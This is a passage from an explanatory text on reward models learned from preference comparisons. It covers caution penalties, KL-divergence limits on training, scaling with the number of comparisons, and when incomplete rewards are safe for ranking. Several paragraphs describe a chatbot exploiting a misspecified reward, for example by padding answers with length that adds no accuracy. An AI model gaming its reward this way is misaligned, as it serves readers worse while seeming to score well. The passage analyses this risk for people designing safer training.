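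Caution helps if humour is on the list of attributes but never differs within a pair, because the deduction discourages the system from changing humour much in either direction. If the estimate is sparse, the analyst has to calculate the deduction over the full list. Otherwise, an attribute that the L1 penalty dropped for lack of data has neither a weight nor a deduction, and the system can change it freely.

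Caution doesn't help with an attribute that isn't on the list. Suppose accuracy is missing and length has the wrong weight as a result. Because the data still contain plenty of variation in length, more comparisons shrink the deduction for length without correcting its weight.

### Limits on how far the system moves

Developers also often limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. They measure this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which is zero if the chatbot behaves as before and grows as the chatbot favours answers it would rarely have given originally. Zhu and colleagues point out that this limit works much like caution, because it keeps the system close to the answers the data cover.

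*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the quality of the original answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a limit of K prevents the average quality from rising by more than σ√(2K). The same argument shows that it can't fall by more than that either. With K = 0.5, for example, even a completely wrong reward can lower the average by at most one standard deviation, but the limit also caps any gain at one standard deviation. The bound provides little information about rare disasters, which don't follow a bell curve.

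Aouad and colleagues also studied how the number of comparisons, M, affects the best limit. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. They tested this by having a large reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, training smaller reward models on the labels, and using those to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain closely followed √log M, but for the smallest model log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M).

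Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4 and roughly doubles log M, so 500 times as many comparisons would justify moving only about twice as far.

The theory behind this pessimistic result assumes that the qualities of different answers are unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about other answers. Sparse preferences are a much more favourable case. In the running example, 500 comparisons usually give an estimate about 10 degrees from w. If the options have independent Gaussian attributes, choosing the one this estimate scores highest achieves about 98% of the possible gain, however many options there are. Real reward models nevertheless followed the pessimistic formula, which suggests that they don't generalise to new answers as well as an accurate preference vector would.

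### When a sparse reward is safe enough

An incomplete reward is safest when used to rank ordinary options. When a system uses the estimate that ignores 990 small weights to choose the best of 100 options with independent Gaussian attributes, its choice is on average 2.2 standard deviations better than a typical option, compared with 2.5 for the true weights. The loss stays at about 11% however many options there are, because the system can only choose among existing options and can't worsen the ignored attributes to improve the others.

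Even the reward with the wrong sign on length works somewhat here. Among 100 answers from the usual source, the longest is on average 2.5 standard deviations longer than a typical answer. Because length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6, it is also on average 1.5 standard deviations more accurate. For the reader who dislikes length, the net gain is still about 1.0. The same reward did harm when the chatbot could add padding without improving accuracy.

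This safety disappears if the people or systems that produce the options respond to the ranking. If a website ranks answers by a score that favours length, writers have a reason to pad their answers, and the correlation with accuracy weakens. Ranking is also riskier if the score is occasionally far too high, because the top option is then likely to be one that the score overrates. If an ignored attribute could do serious harm, such as a dangerous drug interaction in medical advice, someone should check for it separately, even if it has little effect on ordinary comparisons.
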